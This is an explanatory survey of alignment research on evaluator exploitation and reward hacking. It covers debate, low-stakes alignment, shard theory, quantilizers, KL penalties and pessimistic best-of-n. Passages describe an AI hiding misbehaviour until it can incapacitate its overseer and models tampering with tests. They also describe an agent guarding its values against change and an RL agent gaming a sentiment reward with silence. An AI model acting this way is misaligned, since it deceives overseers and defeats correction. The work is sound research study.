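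In a debate, the honest side might need an impossible amount of computation to find the flaw in a clever lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies forms of debate meant to avoid this. It treats a debate as a game in which one side's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other side's is the probability that the judge doesn't. For questions that have a suitable set of rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff whatever its opponent does, even if the honest debater has limited computation. Training by self-play should then favour honesty. The mathematics assumes a judge that follows a fixed procedure, but a human judge may be tired, biased or open to flattery.

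According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the central assumption of debate is that it is easier for an agent to tell the truth than to lie. The paper asks whether this holds for statements that aren't easy to check, and whether people can judge fairly when the debaters are much better at persuasion than they are. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues avoided both difficulties. Two agents argued about an image of a handwritten digit, but they could do so only by choosing single pixels to reveal to a simple classifier, so they had no chance to use rhetoric. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

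### When no single decision matters much

In Turner's argument, one badly overrated plan is enough to cause disaster. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes situations in which no single plan could do that much harm. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For example, if a reward model overrates confident prose, readers will get some overconfident summaries. People will mark these down, and retraining on the new ratings will gradually reduce the fault. Developers don't need to anticipate every trick, because they can train on the cases that come up.

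Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining can take account of a given one. The aim is that, compared with an aligned model of similar ability, the total loss should grow no faster than

ρk√T

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to ρk/√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, and we ignore constant factors, the total loss over a million decisions is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, the total is 100,000, or 0.001 per decision.

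Christiano reaches this bound by comparing, at each decision, what the actual model does with what the aligned model would have done, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. These differences add up to the total loss. For convex problems, a standard theorem guarantees that gradual retraining keeps the sum within the bound. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so Christiano relies on a looser argument that a similar result should hold.

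The derivation also assumes that the training signal is accurate on average over the decisions the agent actually makes. An agent that has found a flaw may exploit it thousands of times, and an evaluator that keeps approving the exploit will then be inaccurate on average, however well it scores ordinary plans. So when stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every exploit, but they still have to notice one after it happens.

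The condition fails completely if an AI can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training, since it can then do enormous damage before anyone retrains it. Christiano describes how this might happen without warning if an AI learns that its overseer catches and corrects every attempt to cheat, and so behaves well until it can incapacitate the overseer. People would see no failed attempts in between to learn from. Rare but important decisions are also difficult because they give developers few examples to train on. Christiano suggests simulating such cases and showing them to the AI more often in training, but doesn't think anyone really knows how to handle them.

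Things can also go badly when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, the world could still get worse a little at a time. Developers could retrain the AI at any point, but they would have no reason to, because nothing in their evaluations would look wrong.

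### Whether judging is easier than generating

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all need judging to be easier than generating in some form. Turner denies that it is easier when the generator is trying to fool the judge. He also points out that a judge who sees one plan at a time has no fixed scale. A judge asked how happy the world would be if someone helped at a soup kitchen might answer 20 or 0.1, depending on what came to mind first. An agent that can predict these answers will prefer whichever plan the judge happens to score most generously.

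In his work on designing rewards, Christiano partly addresses the problem of scale by having the judge compare two plans instead of giving each a number. Two agents propose rival plans, and each is rewarded according to how strongly the judge prefers its own. When neither agent can improve on its strategy, neither will choose a plan that is clearly worse than another it could think of. Comparing plans makes the judge more consistent, but a plan that deceives the judge can still win.

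The reply to Turner's main point is that the judge doesn't have to work alone. In a debate, a second model as capable as the generator tries to win by showing the judge what is wrong with the plan. The question is then whether exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one. It clearly is with the invoices, but nobody has shown this for plans whose harm depends on many subtle judgements. Turner also suspects that any model set to check for tricks could itself fall for one.

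In December 2022, Christiano discussed a version of this question with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He described a simple scheme in which people rate a random sample of an AI's decisions with the help of AI supervisors. If the AI can expect a low reward for anything it knows people would dislike on reflection, training should favour an AI that tries to act well. He saw two main ways this could fail. The ratings might not be good enough, which the supervisors can help with. Or the AI might earn high rewards only to serve long-term aims of its own, which it would pursue once circumstances changed, and the supervisors do not remedy that.

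Alfour proposed a thought experiment. Suppose a planner's supervisors can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to make plans that reach years ahead, and recommends one that will turn out badly in the distant future. The supervisors approve it because they can't judge consequences that far ahead.

Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead, since it had never carried out such a plan either. He expected the explanation to apply to the supervisor too. In the version they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are parts of a single network and learn from the same data. The planner proposes plans, and the supervisor answers people's questions about them. Alfour suggested that a planner might go online and try ten teaching techniques until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor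 would learn from the same ten attempts. If the planner proposed using a tool, the supervisor would help judge whether that was a good idea, and both would see the result.

This is a good reply to the claim that planners are bound to outpace their supervisors, and Alfour didn't offer a mechanism that would help only the planner. But sharing knowledge doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will use it honestly. The supervisor is rewarded for answers that people judge to be accurate, so when people can't tell whether an answer is accurate, a convincing one may be rewarded as much as a true one. Christiano said his own research concentrated on this problem, where the planner implicitly understands what a plan will do but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding when it answers.

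Alfour also worried that the AI would gradually become part of a larger system of tools and successor AIs that nobody had aligned. Christiano called this "buck-passing", because if the first AI is hard to align only because it will build a second one that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why the second is hard. He added that supervisors can count a plan's effects on later systems among its consequences. Alfour wasn't persuaded, and expected those effects to become harder to see as the system grew.

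Alfour and Christiano also disagreed about how much researchers could find out in advance. Alfour doubted that good behaviour in the laboratory would carry over to the outside world. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study in the laboratory how agents exploit evaluators before this became dangerous, and measure whether their remedies worked. But he warned that if unaided people do the rating, the failures may appear only once the AI is more capable than the raters.

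## The case for agents that value outcomes instead of scores

Shah would use a strong evaluator in training and accept whatever motives the agent ends up with. Turner thinks developers should work on the motives. He wants an agent that cares about what the scores were supposed to measure, such as diamonds or hard work. He would still use scores to train it, so his proposal depends on the claim that an agent rewarded for making diamonds can come to care about the diamonds instead of the rewards.

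### What a reward does

Turner defended this claim in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network so that the computations behind the action become more likely to run in similar situations. Just before the press, the robot was probably working out where the rubbish was and how to grip it, so the press strengthens those computations. It strengthens an interest in the button only if the robot was already acting to get the button pressed.

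The simplest algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights after an action by

α R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the steps. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and the reward only determines how far the weights move. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward, let alone want it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.

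Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes and people mostly want other things. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then equally favours robots that want reward, robots that want to reach the goal and robots that want red objects. Turner's argument is good, but it also means that developers can't assume the robot will want the goal.

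Some textbook theorems guarantee that an algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. People don't explore that thoroughly. They can decide not to try cocaine, even if they would find it extremely rewarding. Turner thinks a robot that cares about tidying would similarly leave its reward button alone if it understood that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

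Turner limited the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the world to plan with. One critic answered that the limit doesn't help much, because a network trained this way may learn to plan internally, and that planner may aim for reward.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. He had reasoned that an agent would form other values long before it had a concept of reward, just as children love their friends before they learn any neuroscience. But language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably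 chooses getting the reward over finishing the task when it can't do both.

A reply to that essay suggests the distinction may matter less than Turner thinks. Its writer believes that models like OpenAI's o3 want, in some weak sense, to "solve the task", and that they can count tampering with the tests as solving it. An agent that wanted to solve the task no matter what might be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that wanted reward. OpenAI has tried to tell such motives apart by making a model choose between what its grader rewards and what a user or developer prefers.

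### The child who values hard work

The mother in Turner and Baker's story could instead have made her son care about hard work itself. Turner calls this version of the son "value-child" and describes his first morning at school.

His friends run up and start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he'll still be thinking about the game in Mr Buck's maths class and will learn less. He traces the problem to the conversation and looks for a way out of it. He asks one of the boys about problem 3 in the homework and starts to walk away. He isn't aware of most of this reasoning. He just feels a little uncomfortable and wants an excuse to leave.

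Value-child does evaluate his plans, since he compared two possible mornings and chose the one he rated higher. But his goal was to learn some maths, and the high rating was a by-product. If he could get an even higher rating by deluding himself about how much he would learn, he would refuse, because the delusion wouldn't teach him any maths. Evaluation-child's goal is to get high marks from his mother, so he would welcome a trick that raised them.

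One commenter thought that Turner sometimes blurred this distinction. The commenter argued that everybody follows an inner evaluator in the sense that they do what they feel motivated to do, which is close to a tautology, but that having that feeling is a hedonist's goal and not most people's. Turner couldn't find any disagreement between them.

### Why the values can be imperfect

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. He calls such a collection a "shard". A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small rules. One makes you grab a sweet when you see it. Another makes you plan a detour to the sweet shop when you are hungry and low on sugar, and a third makes your mouth water when you hear the word "sweets".

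You could delete the third rule, or change how hungry you have to be before it applies, and you would still like sweets. Similarly, two pupils can both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. But if someone replaced the concept of a sweet with the concept of a flower in every rule, you would eat flowers when you were hungry. Turner accepts that the central concept has to stay at least roughly the same.

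Values can also be bad in situations that never arise. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he is in one particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself and isn't there already, he will stay away and try to change. A score-seeking agent with a flawed evaluator will instead seek out situations where the flaw raises its score. But another researcher, Charles Foster, pointed out that a value that depends on the situation may also fail to operate when it is needed. An agent that learned to be considerate in training might not be considerate elsewhere.

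Turner next claims that values direct an agent's search and aren't its target. If you like sweets, the rules that make up that liking lead you to plan ways to get sweets. You don't try to activate those rules as strongly as possible. A machine that searched for whatever activated them most would probably find something bizarre, even though your liking for sweets is genuine.

He also claims that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking will try not to fool itself. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could spend the next hour improving its methods of making them, or could simulate a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it that the simulation makes diamonds. If the agent understands itself well enough, it will predict that the simulation would lead to a false belief and few diamonds, so it will work on its methods. A score-seeking agent might make the same prediction and still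 choose the simulation, if being persuaded would produce a higher score.

Turner accepts that such an agent can be fooled. One reader imagined value-child learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that value-child could make this mistake, and said only that he wouldn't go looking for mistakes like it. An agent's values can also lead it into motivated reasoning. An agent that likes luxury and cares about other people might justify buying a golden laptop by stressing how much the purchase would help the economy. Turner expects such reasoning to fade as an agent becomes more intelligent and reconciles its values. Reflection gives an agent much less protection from errors it has no reason to suspect than from errors it can foresee.

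### The planning program

Turner also wrote a short piece of pseudocode to show how an agent that values diamonds might plan:

1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Predict its consequences, and let the diamond value rate them.
2. Ask the agent's model of the world for five possible changes to the plan.
3. Predict what would happen with each change, and keep a change if it leads to more predicted diamonds.
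4. Repeat until no suggested change improves the plan, and carry it out.

The plan might be to look for diamonds nearby or to start a different search, for example through ways of improving diamond synthesis. Turner says the program leaves out a lot and that a real agent would do many of these things at once.

Unlike an exhaustive search, this program considers only changes that the agent's own experience suggests, so it is unlikely to come across a plan that hypnotises its reader. But it keeps any change that raises the predicted total, including those whose benefits it overestimates, and many small steps can add up to a badly overrated plan. Only the agent's model of the world can protect it from self-deception, by predicting that a misleading line of thought won't produce diamonds.

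Shah sees the program as a planner attached to an evaluator. He doesn't think considering two or three plans is safer in itself than considering millions. A capable agent doesn't pick them at random, so their safety depends on how it came up with them. He thinks the precautions that would make this program safe would also make a score-seeking agent safe.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, took a similar view. He suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never learn and look only at a plan's results. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion remembered examples would work as before if it lost a few of them, just as the liking for sweets would. Byrnes and Turner later discussed this, and Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing.

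### How the values get there

Shah agrees that an agent with good values would avoid the problem of tricking an evaluator, but he asks how it got those values. The mother might have tried to raise value-child and ended up with "almost-value-child", who values doing difficult things and keeps enrolling in harder courses as his grades get worse. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the agent for producing it, and so teach the agent to value pictures. An agent whose trainers rewarded it for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks" might make real diamonds for years and then fill the universe with clear quartz.

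Turner had already described how the training might go, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He chose diamonds because they are simpler than human values. In his scenario, the agent first learns about the world from large amounts of data, and learns to move by imitating people. By then it has a concept of a diamond. Its trainers then run between 50 and 1,000 trials, rewarding it for approaching diamonds and penalising it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. The concept of a diamond separates the rewarded cases from the others, so Turner expects training to connect that concept to the agent's decisions instead of building a new one.

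The trainers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. Every task strengthens the agent's interest in diamonds, but only the mazes strengthen an interest in mazes. Eventually the agent understands its own training and wants to go on valuing diamonds, because otherwise it would make fewer of them. It tests changes to itself on copies and reverses any that weaken this value. In the end it kills everyone and makes a huge number of diamonds. Turner allows this ending because he only wants to show that simple methods could produce a lasting goal. He expects it to be harder to tell an equivalent story for human values.

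*Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, predicts that this training would produce a jumble of goals. The agent might care about glittering things, about stones cut in certain styles, or about being near diamonds rather than about how many exist. Turner asked why these goals would replace a diamond value instead of existing alongside it. He admitted that the diamond value might not form properly, which was one of the main ways he expected his story to go wrong, but he thought fairly simple measures could probably prevent this. Soares also doubted that training centred on diamonds would ever produce a generally intelligent agent.

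John Wentworth, who also works on alignment theory, argued that trainers make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and that an agent that learns the pattern will earn more reward than one that simply likes diamonds. If the trainers tend to accept convincing fakes, "things that look like diamonds to people" predicts the rewards better than "diamonds" does. Turner answered that the agent would know about diamonds before it knew anything about its trainers, so it would come to value diamonds first. He expected occasional mistakes to weaken that value a little without replacing it. Wentworth replied that the agent doesn't have to understand its trainers, since it only needs a simple rule that matches their mistakes. He added that the agent would also have to build the concept "approach diamonds" out of several others.

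A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* noted that the story relies heavily on early values shaping later ones. The commenter suspected that this effect might shrink in very large networks, where each update changes the weights only slightly, but wasn't sure, because larger networks also train on more data. Turner replied that reinforcement learning can exploit only the reward errors that the agent encounters as it explores, and that an agent's love of diamonds will affect how it explores. Wentworth's argument is strongest for errors that come up constantly in training, while Turner's is strongest for errors that the agent would have to seek out.

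Even if Wentworth is right, Turner's approach makes the evaluator's job easier in one respect. If an agent seeks high scores, its evaluator has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, for as long as the agent is in use. In Turner's story, the trainers have to judge only what the agent actually does, and only until it can protect its own values. Shah doubts that they could stop at that point. He points out that if people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness, and an agent with good values might do the same.

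Shah would keep working on debate and amplification because trainers need good evaluators to catch wrong values. He expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to value outcomes directly, even if developers use those methods. Turner agreed that the methods would produce such agents, but he said it would be "quite stunning" if a new understanding of motivation left everyone's research priorities unchanged. He wanted more work on how training forms values and less on evaluators that nobody can exploit.

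### Wrong values compared with wrong evaluators

Shah thinks Turner compares an evaluator that fails with values that work. Any capable agent selects its plans very strongly for something. An agent that seeks scores may trick the evaluator, while one with values of its own may want something other than what people intended and pursue the wrong outcomes with all its ability. You have to compare these two dangers before preferring one design, and Shah finds it unclear which is worse.

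Turner answers that small errors matter much less in an agent's values than in an evaluator whose scores the agent tries to maximize. One badly overrated plan can ruin a score-seeking agent, while a person can love their mother without loving her in some exactly correct way. Shah says small errors also matter less in evaluators when the agent can't exploit them. He also distinguishes between losing part of a value and learning the wrong one. Deleting one of the rules behind an agent's value for diamonds may do little harm, but an agent that values pictures of diamonds will make pictures. The examples of sweets and schoolwork involve the first kind of error and provide little evidence about the second.

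Byrnes argued that Turner's design appears free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may welcome a clever new way of making what it calls diamonds, which the programmer would consider a loophole. Shah gave the example of an agent that could make its factories 0.001 per cent more efficient by letting in some impurities. With so many factories, it has good reason to work out how impure a diamond can be. Shah thought one could describe this as a search for errors in the agent's concept of a diamond. Turner saw a difference, because this agent would want to avoid errors while a score-seeking agent would look for them.

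A similar case came up in a 2023 online discussion about whether AI systems need to withstand deliberate attack. Training has left a hypothetical agent valuing both diamonds and "liemonds", an invented substitute that is much easier to make. A critic of Turner's view expected a capable agent to discover liemonds and make them in large quantities.

A defender replied that the agent would have no particular reason to think of liemonds, because training had strengthened the habits of thought that lead to diamonds. The critic answered with the example of a person who values saving lives and might decide to save a great many by freezing people's heads and later uploading their minds to a computer. Judged by genetic fitness, this is an absurd loophole, because the uploaded people have no genes, yet an intelligent person can arrive at it without looking for loopholes. The example seems to merge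 two cases that Turner distinguishes, but it shows that a capable agent can reach an unintended outcome by pursuing its values imaginatively.

The defender added that anything the agent looked up about diamonds would mostly help it find real ones. The critic later used a different example. Reflection would stop an agent that wants a million dollars from tampering with its own mind to believe it has the money, because the agent can see now that it would still be poor. But if training left it rating counterfeit money as highly as real money, it could print a million counterfeit dollars and be satisfied. Reflection wouldn't prevent this, because by the agent's own values nothing would have gone wrong.

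Turner is hopeful partly because he expects a trained agent to have many values, and he thinks that the more it has, the more likely it is that some are ones people would want. When the agent eventually reconciles its values, he expects each to get a share of the future roughly in proportion to its strength. This compromise appeals to him because he would rather be certain of a tenth of the future than have a one-in-five chance of all of it. Wentworth thinks the strongest value might win outright. He also doubts that a partial set of human values would be good enough, citing Yudkowsky's argument that a world shaped by all human values except boredom would be a dystopia. Turner hopes that interpretability research, which examines the computations inside trained networks, will show how values form.

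## The case for limiting the search

Developers may never have an evaluator free of exploitable errors, or know how to give an agent exactly the values they intend, but they can decide how hard to search. An evaluator that would fail under an exhaustive search may be good enough for choosing among ten ordinary answers. Several methods try to keep the search within the range where the scores are still reliable, though each misses some good answers that a harder search would have found.

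### Picking at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. This might be the probability that a person would take that action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of what a person might do. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser that considers only things a person might do.

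MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making some other fatal illness more common. A flawed evaluator might give this plan a high score, but people hardly ever do such things, so a quantilizer is unlikely to pick the plan.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do. Throwing away the bottom 99 per cent of the distribution makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before, and nothing can become more likely than that. So even if every harmful action is in the top 1 per cent, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it was. In general,

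expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Nobody has to know which actions are harmful or how badly the evaluator misjudges them. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score.

Suppose a person makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that copies this person will make one at most once in 10,000 decisions, but the risk adds up. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the person has a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one disaster, while the quantilizer's could be almost 10 per cent, or 63 per cent with q = 0.001.

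The calculation assumes that each decision is dangerous on its own. Suppose instead that a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, and that a person has a 1 per cent chance of taking each, so would complete all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 might complete them every time, if those steps happen to get the best scores. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of whole three-step plans limits the chance to one in 10,000. But the agent can then make a whole plan at most 100 times as likely as a person would, instead of making each step up to 100 times as likely, so a long plan will be much closer to what a person would have done anyway. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly.

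Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Drawing n answers instead of one makes any particular answer at most n times as likely to appear, and so at most n times as likely to be chosen. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers from a trustworthy model is already using something very like a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also depends on which way the evaluator errs. It holds if the evaluator can overrate actions by any amount but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If some actions have enormous benefits that the evaluator misses, a base distribution may be harmless on average only because these benefits make up for frequent harms. A quantilizer could then discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. When the evaluator can miss benefits this large,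 only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car stuck between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned high scores on all three tasks by doing the wrong thing.

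The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human attempts, and they did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The results are better evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for quantilizers in particular.

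*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those with high reward. If few states have a corrupted reward, the agent loses little on average. This only makes sense where visiting a bad state once does no lasting damage.

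### Where the trusted actions come from

Turner and Baker briefly considered quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of plans, and asked what that distribution would be. If all possible plans are equally likely, there may be no value of q for which most of the top fraction would really make diamonds. In their story of evaluation-child, most of the highest-scoring plans involved releasing a second superintelligence, so picking among them at random would be no better than picking the one with the highest score.

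The best reply is to draw plans from human behaviour instead of from a list of all possible plans. A language model trained only to predict human text is a rough way to do this, and developers can sample from it as often as they like. People almost never write programs that release a superintelligence, so such programs should be rare even among the top 1 per cent of what the model writes.

This works for tasks that people sometimes do well. If one attempt in a hundred is good, q = 0.01 is about right. But if only one attempt in a billion would succeed, q has to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee then only limits harm to a billion times that of the base distribution. If a person causes a disaster once in a million decisions, that limit is loose enough to allow a disaster on every decision. Turner's objection therefore still applies to plans that no person could have come up with,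 which concern him most.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. You can safely take an apple at random even if you can't vouch for any particular one. The difficulty is deciding how selective to be. As designers lower q, the results will seem to improve while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

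*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI had suggested a partial answer, which is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to an all-out maximiser if people would rarely do so, because the action then has a low probability in the base distribution. This answer depends on what the base distribution contains.

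### Penalising distance from a trusted model

Developers who train language models usually limit the search with the KL penalty described earlier, so training aims for the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The form of the ideal policy follows from this. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is possible only if the score minus β × log(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives

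new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in full and describes the result as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as applying Bayes' rule, where the starting policy is the prior, the scores are the evidence, and training approximates the updated distribution. With the penalty, the ideal policy can still give any answer the starting policy might have given, instead of giving the single highest-scoring answer every time.

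The protection is weaker than a quantilizer's. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a one-point advantage increased relative probability by a factor of about 22,000, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can increase a probability by a factor of at most 100.

Fixing the KL divergence instead of β doesn't solve this. The same quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution, and it chooses the one-in-a-million disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions. Another policy with the same divergence could choose the disaster 38 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is an average, so nearly all of it can come from making one terrible answer much more likely. The policy with the highest score after the penalty will do this if the evaluator overrates that answer enough. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are relatively common, a policy can even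 get arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence.

### When the trusted model is an imitation

The starting policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so it imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this imitation and still behave very differently from the people it imitates.

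Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator hasn't seen enough people to be sure of this and presses it one time in a thousand. A policy that presses it equally often has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because they never press it. A careful imitator in a new situation has to give some probability to many actions that people would avoid, and reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them more common.

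Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs act exactly like people until a particular new event occurs, and then maximise reward. Until then, they fit the data as well as programs that go on acting like people, so no amount of data counts against them.

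If the extra instruction makes a program 20 bits longer, the program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight (2⁻²⁰). An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximising reward while adding only about 14 nats of KL divergence. The total stays the same however long it keeps maximising. A realistic instruction would probably be longer, but the divergence doesn't depend on how safe the people were. More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

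Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. They found a constant KL penalty hard to tune, because it stopped restraining the agent once the agent had found a rewarding enough strategy. So they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

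With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored half a point. The agent used most of its 20 nats early on to establish the silence, and needed almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it did much the same, but less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

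Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral had learned from. The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

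The experiment supports part of the theory, since the agent used a small budget to switch an imitator to a simple, unhumanlike habit. But it doesn't show that strategies for seizing control of the reward are simple enough for an agent to reach in the same way. The theorem is also about an imitator that no computer could run.

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible theories about how people behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the true theory is in the set, a policy that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people it imitates. They summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".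 The system would need help less and less often as it learned, but someone would still have to be available, and nobody yet had a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model.

### Preferring scores with good support

Another way to apply pessimism is to discount the evaluator's high scores for the kinds of answers it scores least reliably. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this idea to repair best-of-n sampling.

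Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is right about all of them except one. That answer is worthless but scores 1, and the starting model writes it one time in 10,000. The reward model will look excellent in testing, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.01. Best-of-100 sampling will include the bad answer about 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-10,000 sampling will include it 63 per cent of the time, and will select it if nothing else scores as high.

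Huang and colleagues measure how far the chosen answer falls short of what a good policy would have produced. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their guarantee for best-of-n is that the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n

where ε is the root-mean-square error. C measures how much more often a good policy gives its answers than the starting model does, so it is large when the starting model seldom writes anything good. The C/n part shrinks as n grows, because more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The ε√n part grows, because more samples also bring in more of the rare answers that the reward model may have badly wrong.

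If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the total is about 1 for n = 10, 0.2 for n = 100 and 1 again for n = 10,000. Since quality runs from 0 to 1, a guarantee of 1 is worthless. These are worst-case figures, but Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems best-of-n does get worse as n grows. In practice it may be impossible to know the n at which this begins, especially as it can differ between questions.

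Their alternative gives each answer a new probability of

starting probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below the cut-off drop out, and the others gain in proportion to how far above it they are. The formula comes from replacing the KL divergence in the penalty with another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favours answers that used to be rare. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as before. The bad answer in the example would then appear at most 11 times in 10,000.

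A developer draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate the cut-off. The algorithm then goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability that rises with its score, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to the formula without making the choice greedier, as it would in best-of-n, so the guarantee never gets worse as n grows. With β set correctly, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example, and no method can guarantee a much smaller one from the same information. But the correct β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

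Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on school mathematics problems, harder mathematics problems, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. With 8,192 samples and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n made a small language model 5.6 per cent less accurate on the school problems than it was with no selection, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9 per cent more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

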